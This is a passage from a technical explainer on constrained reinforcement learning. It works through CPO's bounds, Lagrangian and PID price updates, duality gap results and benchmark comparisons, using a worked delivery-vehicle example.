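Next, the states can only change as much as the actions make them. The total variation distance $D_{TV}$ between two policies in a state is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities, so going from 10% to 30% on the fast route gives 0.2. Achiam and colleagues prove that

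$$\sum_s \big|d^{\pi'}(s)-d^{\pi}(s)\big| \le \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\big[D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\big].$$

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because a different action now can lead to different states for the rest of the episode.

The last step converts total variation into KL divergence. Pinsker's inequality gives $D_{TV} \le \sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$ in each state, and by Jensen's inequality the average of these square roots is no larger than the square root of the average. Inside the trust region, the average total variation is therefore at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. If the surrogate cost of the new policy is within the limit $d$, the three steps together give

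$$J_C(\pi') \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

A matching bound limits how much return the agent can lose in one update. Both bounds use the average divergence, which TRPO controls in practice, so they give TRPO's heuristic a theoretical basis. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) had already used the same two inequalities to bound TRPO's worst-case loss of return, but without cost constraints.

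Achiam and colleagues first consider a conservative update that adds the whole error term to the estimated cost and subtracts a similar term from the estimated return. If the initial policy is feasible and all the expectations are exact, this update never breaks the limit or lowers the return. At $\gamma = 0.99$, though, the safety margin is about $14{,}000\,\epsilon$ times the square root of the divergence. A policy already at its limit may then be unable to change at all, in which case the guarantee holds but the agent learns nothing.

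CPO leaves out the error terms and relies on the trust region to keep the errors small. Its update from the current policy $\pi_k$ is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \frac{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; d - J_C(\pi_k), \qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k) \le \delta,$$

where $\bar D_{KL}$ is the average divergence. Each update measures $J_C(\pi_k)$ afresh, so the surrogate's errors do not add up over training.

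### Two weights and one limit

With thousands of weights, even this problem is too hard to solve directly. CPO approximates it around the current weights $\theta_k$. If $x$ is the change in the weights, the approximate problem is

$$\max_x\; g^T x \quad\text{subject to}\quad c + b^T x \le 0, \qquad \tfrac12 x^T H x \le \delta.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the return surrogate and $b$ is the gradient of the cost surrogate. The current excess over the limit is $c = J_C(\pi_k) - d$, which is negative when the policy's cost is below the limit. The Fisher information matrix $H$ describes how quickly the action probabilities change as the weights change. The divergence has no linear term because it reaches its minimum, zero, at the current policy.

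The trust region is now an ellipsoid around the current weights, and the cost limit is a flat boundary that may cut through it. Suppose there are two weights, with $H$ the identity matrix, $\delta = 0.5$, $g = (1, 1)$, $b = (1, 0)$ and $c = -0.2$, so the trust region is a circle of radius 1. Increasing either weight raises the return equally, but only increasing the first raises the cost, which can rise by 0.2 before it reaches the limit.

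Without the limit, the best step follows $g$ to the edge of the circle at $(0.71, 0.71)$. That would raise the cost by 0.71, which is 0.51 more than the limit allows. Shortening the step to $(0.20, 0.20)$ would meet the limit, with a predicted gain in return of 0.40. CPO instead raises the first weight by the permitted 0.20 and uses the rest of the radius to raise the second weight, which does not affect the cost. Its step is $(0.20, 0.98)$, with a predicted gain of 1.18, compared with 1.41 for the step that breaks the limit.

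An algorithm finds this step through the dual problem, which has one variable for each constraint. In CPO's notation, $\nu$ is the price per unit of cost and $\lambda$ belongs to the trust region. The step is

$$x = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,H^{-1}(g - \nu b),$$

so CPO follows the gradient of return minus $\nu$ times the gradient of cost. This is the gradient of a penalised reward whose penalty comes from solving the problem at each update. (Primal-dual methods instead carry a price over from one update to the next and adjust it gradually.) When both constraints bind, the prices have a closed form,

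$$\lambda = \sqrt{\frac{q - r^2/s}{2\delta - c^2/s}}, \qquad \nu = \frac{r + \lambda c}{s},$$

with $q = g^TH^{-1}g$, $r = g^TH^{-1}b$ and $s = b^TH^{-1}b$. In the example, $q = 2$ and $r = s = 1$, which gives $\lambda = 1.02$ and $\nu = 0.80$. Near this solution, each extra unit of permitted cost would be worth about 0.80 in return.

Achiam and colleagues' dual formulas omit a factor of two because they are for the trust region $x^THx \le \delta$. Using them unchanged would give the step $(0.20, 0.68)$, which is safe but shorter than necessary.

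The same problem with other values of $c$ shows everything the update can do:

| Excess $c$ before | Step | Price $\nu$ | Predicted change in return | Predicted excess after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | +1.41 | −0.79 |
| −0.2 | (0.20, 0.98) | 0.80 | +1.18 | 0 |
| 0.5 | (−0.50, 0.87) | 1.58 | +0.37 | 0 |
| 1.5 | (−1, 0) | none | −1 | 0.5 |

At $c = -1.5$, no policy in the trust region can reach the limit, so CPO takes the same step as TRPO. At $c = 0.5$, the policy is over the limit, but the trust region still contains policies that meet it, and CPO can correct the violation and improve the return in the same step. At $c = 1.5$, the first weight would have to fall by 1.5, and the circle has a radius of only 1. No feasible step exists, so CPO ignores the return and takes the recovery step

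$$x = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^TH^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b,$$

which reduces the cost as much as the trust region allows. Here that is $(-1, 0)$. The excess falls to 0.5, and the next update can deal with the rest if the gradients haven't changed.

### From two weights to nine thousand

Each CPO update on a robot goes through these steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states, actions, rewards and costs.
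2. Estimate $g$, $b$, $H$ and $c$ from this data.
3. If the approximate problem has a feasible step, solve the dual and propose that step. Otherwise, propose the recovery step.
4. Shorten the proposed step until the sampled data confirm that it meets the cost limit and stays inside the trust region.

The matrix $H$ is the main computational difficulty. For the humanoid's network of about 9,000 weights, it has about 81 million entries, and computing the step requires $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$. Like TRPO, CPO uses the conjugate gradient method, which solves $Hy = g$ approximately without storing or inverting $H$. The method only needs to multiply $H$ by one vector at a time, and each multiplication takes about as much computation as a gradient. Schulman and colleagues found that ten iterations were enough for TRPO. They computed the products on a tenth of the data, which reduced the total computation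 to about that of one extra gradient. CPO must also solve $Hy = b$, and one more such system for each additional limit.

The backward search in step 4 catches errors from the linear and quadratic approximations. Suppose one weight $\theta$ sets the vehicle's probability of taking the fast route through $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The vehicle currently takes that route on 25% of trips, and the limit is 30%. Under the linear approximation, raising $\theta$ by 0.267 would bring the vehicle exactly to the limit. Because the curve bends upwards, the actual figure would be 30.3%. Shortening the step by a fifth brings it down to 29.2%. Schulman and colleagues report that without this search TRPO occasionally took large steps that ruined its performance.

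Achiam and colleagues specify the recovery step only for a single constraint, and later researchers have changed it. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a related algorithm, ACPO, whose recovery step also includes the gradient of the return. If the backward search finds no acceptable step within a fixed number of attempts, ACPO leaves the policy unchanged. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) extends CPO by adding a constraint on rare, very costly episodes to the one on average cost. When no step satisfies both constraints, the algorithm first brings the average cost back within its limit.

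### What the guarantee is worth

The bound on the next policy's cost is a real theorem, but at ordinary settings it says very little. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the allowed excess is

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02}\times 0.99}{0.01^2}\,\epsilon \approx 1{,}400\,\epsilon.$$

If $\gamma = 0.99$ and the cost on each step is 0 or 1, the discounted total can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$ under any policy. With a limit of 10, the theorem's bound therefore excludes no possible cost unless $\epsilon$ is below about 0.064. The 2017 experiments used $\gamma = 0.995$, which raises the allowed excess to about $5{,}600\,\epsilon$ and the largest possible cost to 200.

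$\epsilon$ shrinks as the two policies get closer. If the policy changes equally in every state and no action has a cost advantage above 1 in absolute value, $\epsilon$ is at most $\sqrt{2\delta}$, or 0.14. The allowed excess at $\gamma = 0.99$ is then 198, still about twice the largest possible cost. Reducing it to 1 would require a $\delta$ about 200 times smaller and steps about 14 times shorter. And because $\epsilon$ is a maximum over all states while $\delta$ limits only the average change, a large change in one rarely visited state can keep $\epsilon$ high while adding little to the average.

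Tangri and Calliess make the same observation about $\gamma$: the bound loosens as $\gamma$ approaches 1 unless the trust region shrinks to compensate. They add that their own bounds, like those for CPO, leave out the error from estimating advantages and expected costs. The theorem applies to an update with exact quantities, and the implementation replaces nearly all of them:

| Quantity | Ideal update | Implementation |
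|---|---|---|
| Cost of the current policy | Exact | Average over sampled episodes |
| Reward and cost advantages | Exact | Estimates that rely on neural networks |
| Return and cost surrogates | Solved as they stand | Linearised, then checked on the samples |
| Average KL divergence | Exact | Quadratic, with an approximate solution for $H^{-1}$, then checked on the samples |
| No feasible step | Outside the theorem | Recovery step |

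These errors can be large. Each humanoid update used 50,000 steps of data, or about 50 full-length episodes. If episode costs had a standard deviation of 10, the estimate of the average cost would have a standard error of about 1.4, against a limit of 10. The backward search can't detect this error because it checks the proposed step against the same samples.

Achiam and colleagues estimated advantages with a method that has a setting between 0 and 1 for how much weight to give events far in the future. For the ant and the humanoid, a setting of 1 for costs led to large overestimates of the cost gradient $b$ and to unsafe steps, so they lowered it to 0.5. In the two-weight problem, for example, with $c = 0.5$ and $b$ estimated as $(2, 0)$ instead of $(1, 0)$, CPO would lower the first weight by only 0.25 and leave half of the violation in place.

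The guarantee on return also requires the current policy to satisfy the cost limit, a condition that Achiam and colleagues don't state. They say that CPO inherits TRPO's bound on lost return because it is a trust-region method, but the proof of that bound relies on the update being allowed to keep the current policy. When the current policy exceeds the cost limit, the update can't keep it, and correcting the violation may require a loss of return that the bound doesn't cover. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* gives a weaker worst-case bound on return for its own algorithm and attributes the difference to the constraint.

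Later summaries can make CPO sound safer than it is. *CSPO* (2026), which introduces a competing method, says CPO's update "enforces feasibility at each iteration". This is true of the linearised problem when it has a solution, but the theorem's bound on the agent's constraint violation may be larger than any possible cost. Only the experiments show that actual violations can be much smaller.

### The 2017 experiments

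Achiam and colleagues tested CPO in five simulated environments with two kinds of task. In Circle, the robot earns reward for moving fast along a wide circle and incurs a cost of 1 for every step outside a narrow strip. For the ant robot, the circle has a radius of 10 and the strip extends 3 units to either side of the centre. There are no walls, so only the cost discourages the robot from leaving the strip. The best permitted path follows the strip's straight edges.

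In Gather, the robot earns 10 for each apple and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb it touches. The point robot has two apples and eight bombs around it, while the ant has eight of each and loses 10 if it falls over. Achiam and colleagues did not train the humanoid on this task.

| Environment | Cost limit | Steps per episode | Steps per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 5 | 50–65 | 50,000 |
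| Ant-Circle | 10 | 500 | 100,000 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 10 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Point-Gather | 0.1 | 15 | 50,000 |
| Ant-Gather | 0.2 | 500 | 100,000 |

TRPO, which did not take the cost into account, exceeded the limit in every environment, so the limits ruled out the best unconstrained behaviour. CPO kept the cost near the limit in all five environments and almost exactly at it in the two point-robot environments. These results are averages over 5 training runs for the point robot and 10 for the others. An average at the limit can include individual runs well above it.

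In every environment except Point-Gather, the agent was trained on a stricter cost than the true one. Achiam and colleagues trained a small network to predict the probability that the robot would enter an unsafe state within the next few steps (5 for the point robot, 20 for the others). They added this probability to the cost, with a much smaller weight in Ant-Gather. The added term is never negative, so a policy that keeps the total within the limit also keeps the true cost within it. The term also gives the agent a signal before a violation occurs, which helps when violations are rare.

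Achiam and colleagues call this cost shaping, and they trained the ant with and without it. CPO came close to meeting the limit on the true cost without shaping, and adding it almost eliminated the remaining violations. The approximations in CPO therefore caused some excess cost, which a modest margin was enough to offset in these tasks. The main learning curves show the shaped cost for agents trained on it, so an agent at the limit on those curves may have a true cost below the limit.

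To compare CPO with fixed penalties, Achiam and colleagues trained TRPO on the reward minus a constant times the shaped cost, with constants of 1, 5 and 50. (The 2017 paper prints a plus sign, which would reward violations.) On Ant-Circle, the ant trained with a penalty of 1 earned high reward but incurred massive costs, while the ant trained with a penalty of 5 avoided cost but never learned to earn any reward. The delivery vehicle's behaviour changes just as abruptly at a penalty of 6. Some value between 1 and 5 might have worked for the ant, but the designer would have had to find it by trial and error, whereas CPO needed only the cost limit.

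The primal-dual baseline came closer to matching CPO. Achiam and colleagues gave it the same trust-region steps and estimates as CPO, so the two differed only in how they set the penalty on cost. The baseline usually met the limits by the end of training but exceeded them along the way. On Ant-Circle, it roughly met the limit until about update 350, when the ant learned to run and the cost rose faster than the baseline could increase the penalty. Starting with a very high penalty of 1,000 prevented violations by the point robot but could substantially reduce its return.

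This comparison supports the idea that solving for the Lagrange multiplier at each update reacts faster than adjusting it gradually, but it doesn't show that CPO is better than primal-dual methods in general. The baseline adjusted its multiplier at a constant rate, and Achiam and colleagues tried only two rates, 0.001 and 0.01, and reported results for the better one. Achiam's doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), repeats these experiments with more caution. He writes that the results suggest an advantage for CPO, but that "the story is complicated and merits further analysis". By then he had helped build a harder benchmark, which had exposed CPO's limits and led him back to primal-dual methods.

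## Learning the price of a violation

CPO solves for a new penalty weight on cost at every update. Lagrangian methods, also called primal-dual methods, instead keep one weight throughout training and adjust it after each batch of data. They need little more computation than ordinary reinforcement learning. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes the basic version as perhaps the most commonly used constrained algorithm. This version responds late to violations because it raises the weight only after the agent has exceeded the limit.

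### Swapping the maximum and the minimum

With $\nu$ for the price, as in CPO, the Lagrangian is $L(\pi,\nu) = J(\pi) - \nu\,(J_C(\pi)-d)$, and the constrained problem is equivalent to

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{\nu\ge 0}\,L(\pi,\nu).$$

If a policy exceeds the limit, raising $\nu$ lowers $L$ without bound, so the minimum over $\nu$ is minus infinity. If the policy is feasible, the minimum is its return. Maximising this minimum over policies therefore gives the best feasible policy. This is useless as a procedure because it requires knowing in advance which policies are feasible.

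Lagrangian methods solve the dual problem, which has the same two operations in the opposite order:

$$\min_{\nu\ge 0}\,\max_\pi\,L(\pi,\nu).$$

At a fixed price, the inner maximisation is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward $r - \nu c$. The outer minimisation involves only one number per limit. When the agent's best response exceeds the limit, a higher price lowers $L$, and when there is slack, a lower price does. This gives the update

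$$\nu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \nu + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. Textbooks call this dual ascent or dual descent, depending on whether the original problem is a minimisation or a maximisation.

### Adding a price to PPO and TRPO

Retraining the agent fully after every price change would take far too long. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, which Ray and colleagues used as baselines in 2019, alternate between the policy and the price. One round goes like this:

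1. Run the current policy and average the cost over its episodes.
2. Raise or lower the price according to the update above.
3. Update the policy to increase the return surrogate minus $\nu$ times the cost surrogate.
4. Retrain the networks that predict future reward and future cost.

Stooke and colleagues divide the objective in step 3 by $1+\nu$, because a high price would otherwise cause very large changes to the weights. They also predict reward and cost separately, because a single network trained to predict the penalised reward would be out of date every time the price changed.

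PPO keeps the new policy close to the old one by clipping the ratio of new to old probability for each action. With a clip of 10%, if the old policy takes an action 20% of the time, raising that probability above 22% does not increase the objective any further. PPO-Lagrangian can clip the cost surrogate in the same way, so lowering the probability of a costly action from 20% to below 18% does not reduce the surrogate any further.

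TRPO-Lagrangian takes a trust-region step along $H^{-1}(g-\nu b)$, as CPO does, but its price $\nu$ comes from earlier updates. In the two-weight problem with an excess of −0.2, it takes exactly CPO's step if the stored price happens to be the right one, 0.80. With a stored price of 0, it ignores the limit. With a stored price of 2, it steps to $(-0.71, 0.71)$, which lowers the cost even though the limit allows it to rise, and gains no return.

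### Three fast trips in ten

Suppose the price update runs for a long time in the two-road example, starting from a price of 0 with a step size of 1. The vehicle always takes the better route at the current price, and the slow one if they tie. The fast route has a cost of 1, which is 0.7 over the limit, so each update on it raises the price by 0.7. Each update on the slow route lowers the price by 0.3.

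The vehicle takes the fast route for the first nine updates, until the price reaches 6.3. From then on it repeats this cycle:

| Price | 6.3 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 5.9 | 6.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route | slow | slow | fast | slow | slow | fast | slow | slow | fast | slow |

The policy takes the fast route in 30% of updates, whatever the step size, because any other proportion would make the price drift away from 6. Averaged over updates, the cost is 0.3 and the return is 5.8, the highest return any feasible policy can achieve. But each individual policy either breaks the limit or gives up return by staying further below it than necessary. If the designer stops training and keeps the latest policy, the vehicle will repeat that policy's fault on every trip.

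Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove both points for constrained problems in general. If the agent keeps playing a best response to the current price as the price changes, its actions meet every limit in the long run with probability one. Its average reward falls short of the optimum by at most $\alpha B^2/2$, where $B$ is the largest possible difference between the cost on one step and the limit. For the two roads, $B$ is 0.7 and the bound allows a shortfall of 0.245, though the actual shortfall is zero. Their counterexamples show that no such guarantee is possible in general for the last policy.

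One way around this is to save the policies from a whole cycle and draw one at random before each trip, which reproduces the 30% mixture. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead propose training one policy on many prices, with the price as an additional input, and continuing to update the price after training ends. The deployed vehicle would then take the fast route on three trips in ten without randomising, but it would have to keep measuring its costs. The published algorithm also starts the price at zero, so at this step size the vehicle's first nine trips would all be fast.

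The vehicle cycles partly because it has only two roads to choose from. If we add the third road from the earlier example, with a reward of 7 and a cost of 0.3, the vehicle takes the fast route seven times, then switches to the new road when the price reaches 4.9. It stays there because the road's cost equals the limit, so the price stops changing. A robot with continuous actions has many intermediate behaviours, so its last policy may be good, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

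### What a zero duality gap guarantees

Solving the dual problem makes sense only if swapping the maximum and the minimum leaves the answer unchanged. In general the dual value is at least as high as the true optimum, and the difference between them is the duality gap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero for CMDPs if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly below every limit (Slater's condition). The slow road satisfies Slater's condition because its cost is 0 and the limit is 0.3.

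The result is surprising because the return is not a concave function of the action probabilities, and such problems usually have a duality gap. The proof relies on how the best achievable return depends on the limit $d$. For the two roads, this return is $4 + 6d$ up to $d = 1$ and 10 after that. The function is concave, meaning that each equal increase in the limit adds no more return than the one before. Together with Slater's condition, this closes the gap.

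Paternain and colleagues show that the function is concave for every CMDP by averaging the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different limits. The average is the occupancy measure of some policy. Since return and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, that policy's return and cost lie halfway between those of the original two. The best return at the halfway limit must therefore be at least halfway between the best returns at the two original limits.

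This argument requires randomised policies. If the vehicle could use only deterministic policies, its best return would be 4 at every limit below 1 and 10 at limits of 1 or more. At a limit of 0.3, the dual value would still be 5.8, leaving a gap of 1.8 between it and the best return.

A neural network can't represent every policy exactly, so Paternain and colleagues also bound the gap for networks. Suppose that for every policy, the network can match its action probabilities in each state up to a total absolute error of $\epsilon$. The dual value is then within

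$$\big(B_0 + \|\nu_\epsilon\|_1 B\big)\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

of the true optimum. $B_0$ and $B$ bound the reward and the costs, and $\nu_\epsilon$ holds the optimal prices for slightly stricter limits. If both bounds are 1, the price is 6, $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, this comes to 7, out of a largest possible return of 100. Paternain and colleagues concede that most networks in use don't satisfy the assumption, because they output only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance. A vehicle that draws its steering angle from a single normal distribution can't go left on 30% of trips and right on the rest without often steering between the two roads.

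Their convergence theorem also assumes that at every price, the learning algorithm gets within a fixed distance of the best penalised return. Then the dual value comes close to the optimum after at most $\|\nu_0-\nu^*\|^2/(2\alpha\varepsilon)$ price updates, where $\varepsilon$ is a chosen tolerance. For the two roads, with the step size and tolerance both set to 0.1, the bound is 1,800 updates, although the vehicle needs only 84. The theorem establishes convergence only for the value at the current price. The 2019 abstract claims convergence to the optimal solution, but two years later the same four researchers showed in the state-augmentation paper that the policies need not converge to an optimal one.

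Paternain and colleagues tested the method in a small grid world where an agent must cross one of two bridges to reach a goal. The shorter path uses an unsafe bridge, which the agent must avoid with 99% probability. When a shortest-path algorithm found the exact best policy for each price, the duality gap effectively vanished. When the agent instead took one policy-gradient step per price update, the gap shrank more slowly and only came close to zero. The agent learned to use the safe bridge in both cases. The gap widened when the policy had to treat large blocks of the grid as single states, and with the largest blocks the agent couldn't learn the task.

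These results don't make training safe, because a zero gap only means that two optimal values are equal. It doesn't restrict the policies that the agent runs before it finds them. If the price starts at zero, the agent initially learns as though there were no limit. As long as the price never falls back to zero, the total excess cost since the start equals the increase in the price divided by $\alpha$. In the two-road example with $\alpha = 1$, this excess is 6.3 by the time the vehicle first takes the slow route. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the vehicle takes the fast route for 858 updates and accumulates an excess of about 600. Stooke and colleagues point out that the convergence proofs rely on the price changing more slowly than the policy, so the slow price updates that the proofs require also tend to prolong the violations.

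The result also assumes a single set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample for agents that must allow for a range of possible models. As with the two roads, the best response switches from one policy to another at a critical price, but the dual value at that price is higher than the return of any feasible policy. The gap disappears only when the range shrinks to a single model. Averaging occupancy measures no longer works, because a policy has a different occupancy measure under each model. A designer who wants a margin for modelling errors therefore can't assume that the right price will give the best feasible return.

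### Why the price swings

A neural-network agent doesn't jump to its best response. It changes gradually, and this produces smoother oscillations. Suppose the vehicle changes its probability $p$ of taking the fast route at a rate equal to the slope of the Lagrangian, $6-\nu$, while the price changes at the rate $\alpha(p-0.3)$. Combining the two gives

$$\ddot p = -\alpha\,(p - 0.3),$$

which is the equation of a weight on a frictionless spring. If $p$ starts at exactly 0.3 but the price is 5.9 instead of 6, then with $\alpha = 1$ the vehicle swings between 20% and 40% forever. Quadrupling $\alpha$ halves both the size of the swings and the time each one takes.

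Stooke and colleagues build on a 1988 analysis by John Platt and Alan Barr, which gives the same kind of equation for constrained problems in general. Curvature in the objective and the constraint can act as friction, which the two-road example lacks. In a simulated task with a four-legged robot, Stooke and colleagues found that cost and price oscillated throughout training, with the price a quarter of a cycle behind the cost, as in the spring equation.

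In the language of control engineering, the standard update is integral control, because the price is a running total of past excesses. The total is still high after the cost has come back down, and still low when the cost begins to climb. Stooke and colleagues add the two other terms of a PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative), a standard device in industry:

$$\nu = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\,\partial\big).$$

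The current excess is $\Delta = J_C - d$, and $I$ is a running total of these excesses that can't fall below zero. $\partial$ is the increase in cost since an earlier update, or zero if the cost has fallen. With $K_P = K_D = 0$, this is the ordinary Lagrangian method.

For example, take a limit of 25, a previous cost of 20 and a running total of 100, with $K_I = 0.01$ and $K_P = K_D = 0.1$:

| Cost | Integral term | Proportional term | Derivative term | PID price |
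|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.05 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.55 |
| 35 | 1.15 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.65 |
| 25 | 1.15 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 |
| 20 | 1.10 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.60 |

The integral term alone barely reacts. The proportional term raises the price while the agent is over the limit and lowers it as soon as the cost falls below the limit. In the spring equation, it adds friction. With a strength of 2 and $\alpha = 1$, the vehicle that started at a price of 5.9 peaks once at about 34% and then settles back to 30% without dropping below it. The derivative term reacts to a rising cost even before it reaches the limit. The integral term is still needed to hold the price at its long-run level, because the other two terms are zero once the cost settles at the limit.

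### The Safety Gym experiments

Stooke and colleagues added this controller to PPO and tested it in OpenAI's Safety Gym on a simple point robot, a car and Doggo, a four-legged robot with 12 joints. Each update used about 13,000 steps of data. Because cost estimates are noisy, they smoothed the proportional and derivative terms and measured the increase in cost over 15 updates.

On Doggo's button-pressing task, the ordinary method with $K_I = 0.01$ oscillated at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Adding a proportional term with $K_P = 1$ damped the oscillations at all four limits. Raising $K_I$ also reduced them, as in the spring equation, but it lowered the return. At $K_I = 0.1$, the Lagrange multiplier jumped between extremes, so the agent learned almost nothing about reward in some updates and ignored cost in others. With a proportional term and $K_I = 0.001$, the multiplier stayed fairly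 steady and the return stayed high.

Stooke and colleagues scored each training run by adding up the amounts by which its costs exceeded the limit, so that safe updates could not cancel unsafe ones. In all four environments where they varied $K_I$ systematically, adding the proportional term lowered this total at every setting below 0.1. On one Doggo task with a limit of 50, costs stayed steady for $K_I$ above 0.0001 and returns stayed fairly high below 0.1, so the designer could misjudge $K_I$ by a factor of several hundred without much harm. This robustness seems to me more useful than the claim of a new state of the art, which rests mostly on learning curves averaged over four runs per setting.

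The derivative term removed the initial overshoot on the button task. In another test, Stooke and colleagues raised the cost limit during training, from 10 to 35 for the point robot and from 50 to 100 for the car. With the derivative term, costs rose more gradually towards the new limit, which would give a human supervisor more time to intervene.

In every Lagrangian method, multiplying all rewards by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the right price 10 times higher. In the two-road example, the price would have to reach 60, and with a step size of 1 the vehicle would take the fast route 86 times before the price got that high, instead of nine. To reduce this dependence on reward scale, Stooke and colleagues also rescale the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. Training on the point robot's task then looked nearly the same whether they multiplied rewards by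 0.1, 1 or 10.

Achiam, a co-author, had turned to this approach after finding the limits of CPO. Stooke and colleagues left a rigorous analysis of the new terms to future work, so the evidence for PID control is experimental.

### Later tests and a 2026 alternative

Later results are less favourable. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, the benchmark page of an open-source software library, covers 14 tasks with a cost limit of 25 and 10 million training steps, a quarter of the length of Stooke and colleagues' longer runs. The counts below come from its scores:

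| Algorithm | Tasks with average cost over 25 | Highest average cost | Tasks with more return than the plain version |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 6 | 55.5 | – |
| PPO with PID | 6 | 48.4 | 2 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 7 | 59.6 | – |
| TRPO with PID | 4 | 30.0 | 3 |

PID control made costs more consistent. With PPO, it reduced their spread on 11 of the 14 tasks, including all eight navigation tasks. But the agents usually earned less reward, and PPO with PID exceeded the cost limit as often as the plain version. Default settings may explain some of this, since Stooke and colleagues tuned their controllers by hand and used a network with memory.

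*CSPO*, the 2026 method that competes with CPO, tackles the same delay by adding a temporary surcharge to the price. When the policy exceeds the limit by $g$, the effective price is

$$\nu + \frac{\kappa\, g}{\|\nabla g\|^2},$$

where $\kappa$ is a setting between 0 and 1 and $\nabla g$ is the gradient of the cost surrogate. Below the limit the surcharge is zero, so the solutions of the original problem don't change. In effect this is a proportional term that applies only to violations and adapts to the steepness of the cost. If cost changes twice as fast with the weights, a given price pushes the weights twice as far and lowers the cost four times as much. An ordinary price would overshoot there, and dividing by the squared gradient corrects for it.

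CSPO was tested on nine tasks, with five runs each and a cost limit of 25, and kept the average cost within the limit every time. On the point robot's goal task it scored 23.8, compared with 21.8 for PPO-Lagrangian and 6.4 for PPO with PID. On HalfCheetah, a running task, PPO with PID scored 2,798 and CSPO scored 2,008. All these tests used OmniSafe's library, so the poor navigation scores for PPO with PID don't independently confirm those on OmniSafe's own page.

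CSPO has its own tuning problem, since the reported results use $\kappa = 0.85$ for running tasks and 0.3 for navigation. The paper proposes a schedule that sets $\kappa$ from the size of the violation, but the main comparison doesn't use it. The correction also needs an accurate cost gradient, which is hard to get when violations are rare. Because the correction begins only after the policy has exceeded the limit, CSPO can shorten a violation but can't prevent the first one.

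## Later trust-region methods for limits on average cost

CPO tries to keep every new policy within the cost limit, but in practice its policies often swing back and forth across it. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, attribute this to noisy cost estimates and to an update that ignores the limit until the policy is close to it. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, add that the cost estimates tend to be too low.

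The two-weight problem shows how the swings arise. With an excess of −1.5, CPO takes the same full step towards the limit as TRPO. With an excess of −0.2, its step ends exactly on the linearised limit. If the estimated cost is as likely to be too low as too high, about half of such steps end above the limit. The next update brings the cost down, and then CPO moves towards the limit again.

Later methods each change a different part of this update. Many of the results below come from one set of experiments, in which Milosevic and colleagues compared ten algorithms on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. Four tasks involve running under a speed limit and four involve navigation. They ran each algorithm five times per task, for 10 million steps per run, with a cost limit of 25. To measure violations during training, they added up each run's excess costs, as Stooke and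 colleagues did, and called the total "cost regret".

### Separate steps for reward and cost

Projection-based Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO), published by Tsung-Yen Yang and colleagues in 2020, splits each update in two. It first takes TRPO's step $x_R$, which ignores cost. If that step breaks the linearised limit, PCPO then moves to the nearest point that meets it:

$$x = x_R - \max\left(0,\; \frac{c + b^Tx_R}{b^TH^{-1}b}\right)H^{-1}b.$$

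In the two-weight problem with an excess of −0.2, TRPO's step is $(0.71, 0.71)$ and PCPO's projection changes it to $(0.20, 0.71)$. The predicted gain in return is 0.91, compared with 1.18 for CPO, because PCPO doesn't then raise the second weight further, although the trust region would allow it. With an excess of 1.5, where CPO has no feasible step, PCPO moves to $(-1.5, 0.71)$. That point meets the linearised limit but lies well outside the trust region, so the estimates are less reliable there.

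PCPO's caution lowered its reward in the running tasks. On HalfCheetah, it earned 1,228 and CPO earned 2,824, but PCPO's cost regret was 81, compared with 1,142 for CPO.

CRPO, which Tengyu Xu, Yingbin Liang and Guanghui Lan published in 2021, uses each update for either the reward or the cost. If the estimated cost is within the limit plus a small tolerance, it takes a step to increase the return. Otherwise it takes a step to reduce the cost. This needs no multiplier or projection, but it doesn't stop the oscillation. Suppose each step changes the delivery vehicle's probability of taking the fast route by five percentage points and the tolerance is zero. Starting at 28%, the probability rises to 33%, falls back to 28%, and keeps alternating unless the steps shrink.

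### Avoiding the approximation in the weights

CPO linearises the limit in the network's weights and needs an approximate solution involving the matrix $H$. First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS), by Yiming Zhang, Quan Vuong and Keith Ross (2020), avoids both. It first solves the update over all possible policies, as though there were no network. The solution is

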